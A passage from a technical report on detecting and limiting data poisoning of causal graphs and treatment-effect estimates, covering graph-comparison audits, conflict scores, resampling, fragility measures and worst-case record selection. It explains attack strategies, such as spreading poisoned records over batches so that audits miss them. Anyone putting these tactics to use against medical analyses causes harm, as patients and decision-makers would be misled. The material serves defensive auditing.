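An auditor needs a reference to compare a learned graph with, preferably one the adversary could not change. It could be an earlier graph that the hospital trusts, the knowledge of medical experts, data from an independent source, or an experiment. An earlier graph is the easiest to obtain, because a hospital that refits its model regularly already has one.

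### Comparing the new graph with a trusted one

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks*, which members of the South Carolina group published in 2019, describes a two-layer audit for records that arrive in batches. The hospital starts with records it has already checked and the graph learned from them. When a new batch arrives, the first layer adds it to the trusted records, runs the PC algorithm again and compares the two graphs, one pair of variables at a time:

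| Change between the graphs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Arrow reversed, no new v-structure | 2 |
| Link added or deleted, v-structures unaffected | 4 |
| Link added or deleted, creating or breaking a v-structure | 8 |
| Arrow reversed, creating a v-structure | 8 |

The distance between the graphs is the sum of these scores. Losing the arrow from travel to tuberculosis scores 4, because no other arrow points into tuberculosis. Losing the arrow from bronchitis to shortness of breath scores 8, because that breaks the v-structure at shortness of breath.

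Staff check the batch by hand if the distance is above zero, so even a score of 2 raises an alarm. This can cause false alarms, because the group's version of PC chooses some directions at random, and two runs on unpoisoned records can differ. But ignoring every score of 2 would be unsafe, because the score for a reversal depends only on the variable that the new arrow points to. Changing a → b ← c into a ← b ← c therefore scores 2, even though it destroys a v-structure. It would be better to raise an alarm only when the links or the v-structures differ, which means that the Markov equivalence class has changed.

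The distance is also a poor measure of the medical consequences. To estimate a treatment's effect, an analyst uses the graph to choose which other variables to adjust for. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) shows how a change at a single variable can make some or all of these choices invalid.

The first layer can detect any attack that changes the graph, whether the adversary added, altered or withheld records. It will also flag real changes in patients and chance variation. Some algorithms give different graphs when only the row order, column order or variable names change, so *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025) tests stability by shuffling them. An auditor should keep all three fixed when comparing two graphs.

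### Scoring each patient

The second layer examines patients one at a time. For a record with values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, it uses the trusted network to calculate a conflict score:

$$\text{conflict} = \log \frac{P(v_1) \times \dots \times P(v_n)}{P(v_1, \dots, v_n)}$$

The numerator is the probability that this combination of values would have if the values were unrelated. The denominator is the probability the network assigns to it. A positive score means the network considers the combination less likely than it would be if the values were unrelated, and staff check the record.

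In the Chest Clinic network, 1.04% of patients have tuberculosis and 89% have a normal X-ray, so 0.93% would have both if the two were unrelated. Only 0.02% have both in the network, because 98% of patients with tuberculosis have an abnormal X-ray. The ratio of the expected share to the network's share is about 44.5, which is a strong conflict between the two findings.

An adversary may have invented this patient. But the network itself implies that X-rays miss 2% of tuberculosis cases, and a real patient whose X-ray missed the disease gets exactly the same score. These are the scores for four pairs of values, using natural logarithms:

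| Values | Ratio | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, normal X-ray | 44.5 | 3.8 |
| Bronchitis, no shortness of breath | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Smoker, short of breath | 0.79 | −0.2 |
| Tuberculosis, abnormal X-ray | 0.11 | −2.2 |

In the 2018 experiments, the group created a false link by adding 74 smokers who were short of breath. Smokers are often short of breath, so this pair of values is not unusual. The full score also depends on the rest of the record, which the adversary can choose too. A breathless smoker with bronchitis, a normal X-ray and nothing else scores about −1.0, making this one of the most ordinary patients in the clinic.

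The score can flag an unusual patient but not an excess of ordinary ones, so it would miss an adversary who copies typical genuine records, as in one of the attacks that Carreau and colleagues studied. Withheld records also receive no score.

The 2019 experiments give no dependable false-alarm rate, but the network's percentages allow a rough estimate. With all eight values included, about 15% of untampered records have a positive score, or about 300 in a batch of 2,000. Most of these belong to patients who have bronchitis but are not short of breath, or who are short of breath but have none of the three diseases. If staff discarded these records without checking them, later graphs would exaggerate how reliably bronchitis causes breathlessness.

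### An attack spread over several batches

An adversary can delay the first layer's alarm by sending a few poisoned records at a time. Suppose a hospital has records for 20,000 patients, 200 of whom have visited Asia. Ten of the visitors had tuberculosis, but over several batches the adversary has recorded five of them as healthy. Of the other 19,800 patients, 198 have the disease. The chi-square statistic for travel and tuberculosis is now 4.4, which is still above the 3.84 threshold, so PC keeps the link.

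Then a batch of 2,000 genuine records arrives, with 20 visitors, none of whom has tuberculosis, and 20 tuberculosis cases among everyone else. The statistic falls to 3.5 and the link disappears. About one genuine batch in three would contain no visitors with tuberculosis, so this could easily happen by chance. Staff who investigate the batch will find only true records, because the false ones are already in the trusted data.

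The group calls this a long-duration attack. It simulated 12,000 trusted patients followed by four batches of 2,000, and tried six changes to the graph. All six succeeded with the same total number of poisoned records as one-step attacks. In three of them, the batch that changed the graph contained no poisoned records. One of these three attacks removed the link between travel and tuberculosis, another added a link between travel and E, and the third added a link between tuberculosis and lung cancer.

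The audit's first layer caught every one-step attack but failed against the long-duration ones. The group reports that the second layer detected those by flagging conflicting cases in the incoming batches. This is limited evidence that staff could find the poisoned records, because some attacks need fewer than ten, and staff would have to pick them out from hundreds of genuine patient records that also have positive conflict scores. The group tested the audit on only one synthetic network, with eight variables, and was still looking for a way to distinguish poisoning from a real change in the patient population.

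The audit also assumes that the starting data are clean. If the adversary had already poisoned those data so that the trusted graph lacked the arrow from travel to tuberculosis, the audit would flag the first clean batch that restored it.

### Following one link over time

Alzahrani and colleagues proposed a different check in 2024. They add a latent (unobserved) variable between two variables to represent the strength of belief in their relationship. The method draws a separate Beta curve for the share of patients with each of the four yes/no combinations of the two variables. Each curve should grow taller as data accumulate, so the method raises an alarm if a peak drops after a new batch.

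They tested it on 15 batches of 2,000 simulated Chest Clinic patients:

| Attack | Batches that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Remove the link between travel and tuberculosis | 3 and 8 |
| Add a link between bronchitis and lung cancer | 6 and 14 |
| Add a link between travel and E | 3 and 12 |
| Add a link between tuberculosis and lung cancer | 4 and 13 |

The causes of some of these alarms can be inferred from the published heights of the curves. In the first test, the number of visitors with tuberculosis rose from 2 to 6 at batch 3 and from 11 to 17 at batch 8. But extra sick visitors would strengthen the link, which this attack is supposed to remove. An adversary who recorded sick visitors as healthy would make the combination rarer, so its curve would become taller and raise no alarm.

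The method seems better at detecting attacks that add patients with a rare combination of values. In the last test, four new patients with both tuberculosis and lung cancer were enough to set off each alarm.

Chance can have the same effect. A clean batch should contain one visitor with tuberculosis on average. If the earlier batches matched that average, three or more such visitors in one batch would usually lower the peak, and about 8% of clean batches contain that many. Over 15 clean batches, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Alzahrani and colleagues claim a low false-positive rate but give no figure. For two of the eight alarms, their text and tables give different combinations as the cause. They leave gradual and very small attacks to future work.

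### Does the graph agree with its own tests?

An auditor without a trusted graph can still look for contradictions within a single run of PC. The algorithm does not go back and compare its finished graph with all the test results. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, turn this comparison into a coherency score:

$$\text{coherency} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of tests that contradict the graph}}{\text{number of tests run}}$$

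On a well-known data set about cars, the PC algorithm produces a graph with no visible conflicts, but the graph's score is 0.917, which means about one test in twelve contradicts it.

This check might have exposed the 2018 attack that removed the link between smoking and lung cancer. If the arrows ran as the adversary intended, the finished graph would imply that the two variables are independent, but they probably still looked dependent in the test across all patients.

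Removing the link between travel and tuberculosis would probably leave no such contradiction. PC would find the two independent in its first round, delete the link and never test the pair again. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that a wrong graph cannot be detected from the run alone whenever some distribution of patients fits both the test results and the graph. An adversary who hides values until the visible records resemble a sample from a chosen graph is trying to create this situation.

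A low score does not show that someone tampered with the data, because small samples and unmeasured causes can lower it. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs and no tampering, learned graphs with low scores tended to be far from the true graphs.

A newer version of PC makes contradictions visible instead of settling them silently. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, try more separating sets for each pair and mark a direction as ambiguous when the results conflict. They also prove a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of links that are false or wrongly directed:

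$$\text{false discovery rate} \le (\Delta + 1)\,\alpha + p$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest number of links at any one variable, $\alpha$ is the significance level, and $p$ is the chance that a preliminary step misses a necessary link. With at most three links per variable and $p$ at 1%, a significance level of 1% keeps the rate below 5%. At the usual significance level of 5%, the upper limit on the rate is 21%.

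The proof requires numerical variables with linear relationships and normally distributed noise, so it does not cover yes-or-no diagnoses. It also limits only false links, not missing ones. Poisoning could also violate the proof's assumptions, because p-values calculated from poisoned records are no longer valid for the real patients.

### How often does an arrow reappear?

Resampling shows how much a graph depends on which patients happened to be in the file. In the most common version, the bootstrap, a computer draws 10,000 records at random from a file of 10,000, allowing repeats, and learns a new graph from them. It does this perhaps 100 times and counts how often each arrow appears.

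In the earlier example, five of the 100 visitors to Asia had tuberculosis in the true records. With those records, the test across all patients would keep the link in about 80% of resamples. After the adversary recorded three of the five as healthy, the link would be absent from the main graph but still appear in about 23% of resamples. An auditor could infer that a few patients could change the result, but not that the records had been altered, because an honest sample that happened to contain two sick visitors would look the same.

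Resampling is less useful against an adversary who alters the data well past the threshold. If the poisoned file showed lung cancer as equally common among smokers and non-smokers, the same test would find a link in only about 5% of resamples, and the absence of a link would look reliable. Resampling draws from the poisoned file, so it can't recover what the adversary removed.

Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, compared four ways of resampling simulated data. Resampling helped to keep false links out of the graph, but no method was best in every setting. They point out that a bootstrap sample repeats so many records that it carries only about as much information as half the original records. An algorithm that treats the repeats as new patients therefore overstates the evidence, and a test with a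 nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly find a link about 17% of the time.

Many arrows learned from real data are unstable even without an adversary. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) learned 12 arrows from a survey of 4,788 people. Five appeared in all 20 resamples, but one appeared in only 15%. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice exposed to silver nanoparticles, found a median frequency of 0.45 for the links in its main graph. According to the paper, these frequencies are not error probabilities.

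*CoLaDAG* resampled whole mice instead of individual samples, because samples from one animal resemble each other. An auditor could do the same with hospitals or data suppliers, or relearn the graph with each one left out in turn. An arrow that depends on a single supplier's data is worth checking, although that supplier's patients may simply differ from the others.

### Arrows that experts require or forbid

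Before seeing the learned graph, experts can list the arrows that must be in it and those that cannot be. A clinic might require an arrow from smoking to lung cancer and forbid any arrow into smoking from a disease that develops later. Most learning software can enforce such lists, but an audit works better if the software first learns the graph without them. If the software is forced to keep the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, nobody will notice that the records no longer support it, and the poisoned records may still reduce the risk that the model assigns to smokers.

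This check would reveal the loss of a well-known link. It would miss a false link that sounds plausible, such as a direct arrow from smoking to shortness of breath. It also offers little protection for new findings, because if an adversary hides a new drug's side effect, no expert will know that an arrow is missing.

Some teams give experts the final decision on the graph. *BayesInsights* (2026), a project on software development at Bloomberg, compared graphs from the PC algorithm and a second algorithm with versions that experts had refined. The experts' versions scored best for fit and simplicity, and the team used the second algorithm's links only as suggestions for the experts to review. An adversary would then have to mislead the experts as well as corrupt the algorithm's output.

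A graph that passes statistical tests still needs this review. In a study of plant genes, *Causal inference of post-transcriptional regulation timelines from long-read sequencing in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2025), at least two competing models always passed the validation tests with very high scores, and choosing between them required biological knowledge. Current AI agents do not seem ready to take over spotting bad data. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), agents flagged poisoned data sets in only 6% of 450 runs, and the best agent did so in 11% of its runs.

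### A second algorithm or a second hospital

Running another algorithm on the same records can expose an attack that exploits a weakness in one algorithm. For instance, rescaling columns can reverse the arrows in a NOTEARS graph, but it does not affect the independence tests in PC. However, if the records no longer contain an association, both algorithms will probably miss it.

Disagreement between algorithms is also an unreliable sign that a graph is wrong. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) tried rejecting any graph outside the Markov equivalence class of the one learned by GRaSP, a score-based algorithm. This rule rejected almost every graph, including the true one.

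In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) count how often the data contradict a graph, then shuffle the names of its variables many times and count again. The data should contradict a good graph much less often than the shuffled versions. This test can expose a graph that is mostly wrong, but a graph with one poisoned arrow would still do better than nearly all the shuffled versions.

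Records from a second hospital can help audit a graph learned at the first, because an adversary inside the first hospital usually can't change them. Auditors should investigate any strong link that appears in only one hospital's graph. Weak links are harder to judge. The link between travel and tuberculosis is missing from graphs learned from about one in five unpoisoned samples of 10,000 patients, so two hospitals with unpoisoned samples of that size would disagree about it roughly 30% of the time. Comparing the size of the association at each hospital is more useful than comparing the finished graphs. Neither comparison helps if both hospitals get their records from the same compromised supplier.

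### Testing the graph with an intervention

An experiment tests an arrow directly. If a graph has an arrow from a drug to a side effect, researchers can give the drug to randomly chosen patients and count the side effects. The result does not depend on the poisoned records, so an experiment can expose a false arrow or a missing one. It can also settle the direction of an arrow when observational data cannot.

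The main drawback of checking a graph with randomised trials is the number of patients they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 5% to 10%, researchers need about 430 patients in each group, and that tests only one relationship. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that assigned patients to smoke. The new data also need protection, since an adversary can alter a trial's records after randomisation.

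Accidents sometimes provide an easier way to test a learned graph. Orchard and colleagues use the principle that a mild abnormality rarely causes an extreme one. Suppose a faulty pump gives a patient far too much of a blood thinner, and a clotting measurement becomes extreme. If the graph has no arrow from the drug to clotting, the extreme measurement has no explanation in the graph.

For each variable other than the one where the fault began, the test calculates how likely such an extreme value would be, given the variable's supposed causes. If the smallest of these $L$ probabilities is $q$, the p-value for the whole graph is

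$$1 - (1 - q)^L$$

With seven such variables and a smallest probability of 0.001, the p-value is about 0.007, so one patient would be enough to reject the graph. On real data, the test rejected a map of a cloud computing service for almost every fault that occurred during heavy traffic. It rejected the graph of a laboratory light device, whose causal relationships are well understood, no more often than chance would explain.

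The test can detect missing or reversed arrows along the path of the disturbance, but it reveals little about the rest of the graph. It applies to continuous measurements such as clotting times, not to yes-or-no diagnoses. The auditor must know where the fault began, or at least how many variables it affected directly. Choosing an event just because its values look strange would bias the result. The auditor also needs untampered records of ordinary patients, because the test's threshold for extreme values is based on them.

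## How can an analyst measure how fragile a conclusion is?

An analyst who cannot tell whether anyone has poisoned the data can still calculate the smallest number of records that would have to change to reverse the conclusion. This calculation, a poisoning audit, requires no trusted earlier version of the data. If changing 3 records out of 10,000 would reverse a finding, one clerk could have produced it, but few adversaries could have produced a finding that takes 2,000 changes to reverse.

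Medical researchers already use a measure of this kind, the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients in a trial whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose statistical significance. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Walsh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2014. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (2026) describes an earlier version by Feinstein. In the example of 100 smokers, 30 of them ill, and 100 non-smokers, 10 of them ill, the index is 8. Reclassifying eight healthy non-smokers as ill raises the p-value from below 0.001 to about 0.07. The index is often smaller in orthopaedic surgery. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, a review of 84 studies of fragility, reports a median of 3 across 18 subspecialty studies.

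A careful trial can have a low index because researchers usually recruit only enough patients to detect the effect they expect, so many significant results have p-values not far below 0.05. The index also works only for comparing yes-or-no outcomes between two groups without adjusting for age or other differences, so other analyses need a more general measure.

### The influence of one record

Suppose every record in an analysis has a weight of 1, and dropping a record means reducing its weight to 0. A record's influence is the rate at which the estimate changes as its weight changes, so dropping the record lowers the estimate by roughly that amount. For the slope of a fitted line, the influence of record $i$ is

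$$\psi_i = \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})\, r_i}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the gap between the recorded outcome and the line. A record needs both an unusual value of $x$ and a large gap to have much influence.

In the dosing example, one invented 130 kg patient reduced the slope from 0.30 to 0.07. That patient's influence is −0.12, so the formula predicts that dropping the record would raise the slope to 0.19. The slope actually returns to 0.30, and the formula underestimates the change because the record has a high leverage, 0.49. In a file of thousands of patients, most records have very little leverage, so the approximation is much better.

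### Dropping less than 1% of the data

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence to look for small sets of records whose removal would change a conclusion. Checking every set is impractical, because even a file of 400 records contains more than a billion sets of four. Their method calculates each record's influence once, drops the records that most support the conclusion, and repeats the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, this proves it is fragile, even if the influence calculation was only a rough approximation.

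They applied this to the Mexican trial of small loans that Carreau's group also used. The estimated effect on profits was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimate to 0.4 and reduced the standard error to 3.19, so that household had contributed about 70% of the estimate's variance. Dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant estimated gain of 7.03 dollars.

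The original estimate in Mexico was already indistinguishable from zero, so a change of sign is not very surprising. The Oregon Medicaid study is a stronger test. In 2008 the state used a lottery to offer public health insurance to low-income adults, and researchers surveyed the participants a year later. Most of the p-values for health benefits were well below 0.01. The table gives the number of people, out of more than 21,000 for each outcome, whose removal changed the finding.

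| Estimated benefit of insurance (standard error) | No longer significant | Sign reversed | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health not poor: +9.9 points (1.8) | 100 | 155 | 219 |
| Not depressed: +7.8 points (2.5) | 42 | 123 | 220 |
| Days of good physical health a month: +1.6 (0.6) | 20 | 87 | 164 |

A standard error does not measure this fragility because it accounts only for chance, and these removals are not random. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the records' influences after each is multiplied by $N$, the number of records. The 95% confidence interval extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ either side of the estimate, so it narrows as $N$ grows. If the influences follow a normal distribution, dropping the most influential 1% moves the estimate by about $0.027\,\sigma$, however large $N$ is. With more than about 5,400 records, this moves the estimate outside the confidence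 interval.

This can happen even when the model is correct and no records are unusual, if the effect is small compared with $\sigma$. Broderick and colleagues also show that a finding of no significant effect is always fragile in a large enough data set, because a small share of the records can push the estimate outside its narrow confidence interval. An adversary could exploit this fragility to make a harmless drug appear dangerous.

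### Records that hide one another

Adding up individual influences can badly underestimate the combined effect of a group of records, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the dosing data contain two copies of the invented 130 kg patient instead of one, giving a slope of −0.01. Dropping one copy raises the slope only to 0.07, because the other still keeps it low. Dropping both restores it to 0.30, but the sum of their influences predicts a slope of just 0.10.

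Huang, Burt and colleagues found in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) that several approximations missed real fragility even in regressions with a single predictor. The only method to pass all their tests was a greedy search, which drops the most influential record, refits the model, and repeats. In the dosing example, this search would find both copies.

The greedy search can still make a mistake that it cannot undo. Its first choice may not belong to the most damaging set of three, for example. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact method for one coefficient. They first subtract from $x$ and the outcome whatever the other predictors explain. Dropping a set $S$ then lowers the coefficient by

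$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

The method starts with a guess $\eta$ for this ratio and scores each record as $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$. It selects the $k$ records with the highest scores, uses them to calculate a new ratio, and repeats until the selection stops changing. This usually took about three rounds, and choosing 100,000 records out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. On data from a loan trial in Mongolia, an early selection in the greedy search prevented it from finding the worst set at larger sizes.

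The result is exact only if the first subtraction stays fixed. In the dosing example, the method predicts a slope of 0.24 after dropping both copies, but the correct slope is 0.30. The prediction is wrong because the method still measures weights from an average that the false records raised.

An approximate search can show that a conclusion is fragile by finding a small set of records whose removal reverses it, but if the search finds none, the conclusion may still be fragile. To show that it is stable, the analyst needs a certified minimum, a number of removals below which no choice of records can reverse the conclusion. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) offered the first practical way to get one, but only for regressions with very few predictors. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) gave a faster method, but its result was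 too weak to be useful when Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) tried it on 4,000 simulated records with 50 predictors in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*.

Rubinstein and Hopkins then produced useful minimums for real studies. In their version of the Medicaid analysis, removing a particular set of 149 records reverses the finding that insurance makes poor health less common, and removing fewer than 40 cannot. For one estimate from a Mexican cash-transfer programme, the two figures are 21 and 17, so there is little doubt about how fragile it is. The method can handle about 30,000 records and 1,000 predictions on one processor core. It covers only linear regression and only removals, so these minimums do not rule out a reversal by a few added or altered records.

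### One unlikely patient can count for fifty

Kim's audit deals with added records and estimates of the average treatment effect. Doctors do not choose treatments at random, so treated and untreated patients usually differ. Analysts can correct for this by weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got. If only 2% of patients of a certain kind are treated, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and stands in for 50 similar patients.

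The estimator that Kim audits combines these weights with predictions of each patient's outcome. It gives each patient a score,

$$\varphi = m_1 - m_0 + \frac{Y - m_1}{p} \;\text{ if treated}, \qquad \varphi = m_1 - m_0 - \frac{Y - m_0}{1 - p} \;\text{ if untreated}$$

and the estimated effect is the average score. Here $Y$ is the patient's outcome. One model supplies $p$, the chance of treatment given the patient's condition beforehand, while others supply $m_1$ and $m_0$, the predicted outcomes with and without treatment.

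Suppose a treated patient had a 2% chance of being treated and an outcome 3 units below the prediction. The weighted term is −3/0.02, so this patient contributes about −150. If 1,500 records give an estimated effect of 0.5, their scores add up to 750. Adding five more patients like this one would contribute about −750 and bring the estimate to about zero. None of the five would have to look impossible, because patients do sometimes receive unlikely treatments or do worse than predicted.

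Such large weights are common when overlap is poor, meaning that some kinds of patient almost always receive the treatment or almost never do.

### Choosing the worst plausible records

An adversary could do unlimited damage by inventing absurd enough patients, so the analyst first lists the records that would pass the hospital's checks. In most of his experiments, Kim built this list from the patients already in the data. For each patient, he created four candidate records, one for each combination of treatment (treated or untreated) and outcome (unusually low or high for that kind of patient). The adversary can use only one of the four. The analyst can also limit how many records each contributor, each site and the whole network may add.

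Each candidate's gain is the distance between its score and the current estimate, in the direction the adversary wants. The audit ranks candidates by gain and accepts each one that does not exceed a limit. In this example, each contributor may add one record and each site two:

| Candidate's source | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, contributor 1 | 150 | accept |
| Site A, contributor 1 | 140 | skip, contributor limit reached |
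| Site A, contributor 2 | 120 | accept |
| Site A, contributor 3 | 110 | skip, site limit reached |
| Site B, contributor 4 | 90 | accept |

With 1,500 original records, the three accepted candidates move the estimate by (150 + 120 + 90)/1,503, or about 0.24.

Kim proves that no other choice of three candidates can move the result further if the analyst does not refit the models. Without refitting, each candidate's gain is the same whichever other records are added, so the adversary only has to maximise a sum. Suppose a selection leaves out the top candidate. If a limit prevents the adversary from adding that candidate, they can swap it for a record in the smallest full group the candidate belongs to. The total gain cannot fall, and the swap breaks no other limit because each contributor belongs to one site and each site to one network. Repeating such swaps turns any best selection into the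 one the scan finds.

The proof fails if contributors work at several sites. Suppose each contributor and each site may add only one record. Contributor P has a candidate with a gain of 100 at site A and another with a gain of 90 at site B, while contributor Q has one with a gain of 90 at site A. The scan picks the candidate with a gain of 100 and must then stop. The two candidates with gains of 90 could have been chosen together, for a total gain of 180.

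An analyst can repeat the scan with larger budgets to find the smallest number of records that could move the estimate to zero, or past any other threshold that matters to the decision.

### Allowing for refitted models

In practice, an analyst who receives new records will refit the models, which usually weakens the attack. Adding several treated patients of a type that is rarely treated raises the estimated chance of treatment for that type, so their weights fall. Their poor outcomes also lower the predicted outcome, so each one falls less far below it. In one of Kim's examples, two added records made the estimate negative when the models were held fixed, but it took four when the models were refitted.

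To rank candidates more accurately, Kim adds a correction to each one's direct effect:

$$\text{total influence} = \varphi(z) - \hat\psi + \bar{q}^{\top} H^{-1} U(z)$$

Here $z$ is the candidate and $\hat\psi$ is the current estimate. $U(z)$ measures how strongly the candidate pulls on the models' coefficients, $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a change in the coefficients, and $\bar{q}$ converts that change into its effect on the average score. The total divided by $n + 1$, where $n$ is the original number of records, predicts how far the candidate moves the refitted estimate.

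In 337 tests with one added record, the correction reduced the typical prediction error by 30%. The correction is less reliable when many records are added at once, so the analyst should add the chosen records and rerun the whole analysis. With moderate overlap and 5% of records added, the estimate moved by 2.25 in the calculation with fixed models, but by only 0.51 when the models were refitted.

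Kim also derives an upper bound on the movement that holds after refitting, if the analyst caps the weights and the models meet certain stability conditions. In 750 simulated attacks, the movement never exceeded this bound. But in every setting he tested, the median ratio of the bound to the actual movement was more than 10,000, so the bound would almost never be small enough to reassure an analyst.

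### Why double robustness gives no protection

The estimator in this audit is doubly robust, which means that with enough unpoisoned data, it gives the right answer if either the model of treatment or the model of outcomes is correct. Kim tested whether this helps against poisoning, using simulated data sets of 1,500 records with a true effect of 0.5. The adversary added 15 records (1%), and Kim then refitted the models. The table gives the median fall in the estimate over 60 data sets for each combination.

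| | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Treatment model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Both correct, random additions | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With poor overlap, 15 chosen records were typically enough to turn a benefit of 0.5 into an apparent harm of more than 1, although both models were correct. Double robustness protects against choosing the wrong model, but not against an adversary who changes which patients are in the data. Even when the model is correct, some outcomes can be 3 units below the prediction, and the weighting multiplies that gap by 50. The random additions had almost no effect because their errors cancelled out, so an analyst who tested the estimate by adding random plausible patients would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

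Removing duplicates would not stop this attack either, because the attacker can spread it over different kinds of patient. With moderate overlap, an attack spread this way moved the estimate by 0.35 at a budget of 0.5% and by 0.51 at 5%. Adding copies of the single worst record moved it by 0.37 at 0.5% but only 0.25 at 5%, because the refitted models adapted to the repeated patient.

### Limits on contributors and caps on weights

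Kim then tested contribution limits on 40 simulated networks, each with eight sites, 20 contributors per site and 1,600 records. The adversary had a budget of 80 records. These are the median movements:

| Limits | Models fixed | Models refitted | Largest share from one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per patient profile | 4.47 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Also 32 in total | 2.62 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.56 | 13% |
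| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.55 | 13% |

All the limits together reduced the movement by 60% when the models stayed fixed, but by only 9% after refitting. Much of the damage evidently came from the first few records. The simulated adversary could also use contributors at every site, which is a strong assumption. An insider at a single site could have added only four records under the strictest rules, so the limits might help much more against that person than they did in the table's results.

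Capping the weights addresses the problem more directly. With a cap of 20, each patient in the worked example contributes −60 instead of −150, so five of them lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.3 rather than to zero. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and 2% of records added, the typical error was 1.37 without a cap, 0.58 with a cap of 20 and 0.23 with a cap of 3. The error on unpoisoned data also fell slightly, from 0.070 to 0.062. But the outcome model was correct in these simulations. If it is wrong, a cap can bias the estimate, because the large weights help correct the model's errors.

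The cap made less difference in real data on 1,566 people, in which quitting smoking led to an estimated 3.40 kg of extra weight gain over ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 chosen records could lower the estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. A cap of 5 reduced these shifts only to 1.12 and 1.21 kg. It also barely changed the original estimate, which suggests that few people had statistical weights above 5. Still, the direction of the finding is fairly stable, because adding 5% more records lowered the uncapped estimate to about 0.04 kg but did not make it negative.

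These figures depend on the list of candidates. Kim's list contains no new combinations of patient characteristics, so a real adversary might do better. The audit also does not cover altered or withheld records. The theory requires fairly simple models of treatment and outcome, but many analysts now use more flexible machine-learning methods.

### Fragile findings can be true, and stable ones false

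A true finding may depend on very few people. In the Chest Clinic example, the link between travel and tuberculosis was real, but only five patients supported it. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves that ordinary regression can withstand the removal of any small fraction of the records when the records are independent and contain few extreme values. This is consistent with the result from Broderick's group, because the change in the estimate shrinks towards zero as the fraction removed does, but removing a fixed 1% can still reverse a small effect.

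When a regression fails this test, it is therefore worth finding the cause. Azar and colleagues examined the 21 households whose removal could reverse the sign of the cash-transfer estimate, and found that they spent an average of 2,670 pesos, compared with 226 for all households. When they refitted the model with a method that limits the influence of extreme outcomes, a greedy search needed 124 removals to reverse the sign. The estimated effect stayed positive but fell from 23 to 11 pesos, so the audit gave good reason to doubt the size of the effect but little reason to doubt its direction. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) develops a formal test of whether a group of records has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would explain.

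A stable finding can still be false, because these audits take the existing data and the choice of analysis as given. If an adversary has already added enough records to push an estimate far from zero, reversing it may take just as many again. The analyst may also have failed to adjust for something important. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (2026) simulates an effect spread across many patients. Many outcomes would have to change to hide this effect, but it often disappears when the analyst leaves out a single variable. In another of the paper's simulations, a few patients supply most of the evidence, and the result is fragile to changes in their outcomes but hardly depends on the choice of variables.

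An analyst can also use the audit to decide which records to investigate. A hospital that cannot check 16,500 charts by hand can still check the 15 that a result depends on. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend looking especially for duplicates and for records from a common source. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the same calculation to choose which records to add or remove.

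## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Suppose a laboratory has 100 readings of the same quantity. Ninety-five honest readings lie near 10, and an adversary has set the other five to 50. The mean is 12, but the median, the middle value of the sorted readings, is still about 10. If the adversary had set the five to 12 instead, they would have been indistinguishable from honest readings but would have raised the mean only to 10.1.

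An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction (the share of records an adversary has corrupted) that lets the adversary shift its result by any amount. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero because one absurd reading is enough, while the median's is 50%. Below that point, false readings can still shift the median slightly. If genuine readings have a standard deviation of 1, five false high readings in 100 raise the median by about 0.07, and collecting more readings doesn't reduce this error if 5% of them are always false. Even without an attack, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean to be equally precise when readings are normally distributed.

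Defences against poisoning include sanitisation, which is meant to remove false records before training, and robust learning, which is meant to fit a good model even when some remain. A third defence, certification, proves a limit on how far a stated number of false records could change the result.

### Filters, and attacks designed around them

A simple filter removes records that lie far from the average of their class, such as a patient labelled healthy whose measurements differ greatly from those of other healthy patients. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this filter and four others in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. One measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, and another measures distance to the nearest neighbours. A third removes records that a trained model fits badly, and the fourth removes records that depart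 from the data's main patterns of variation.

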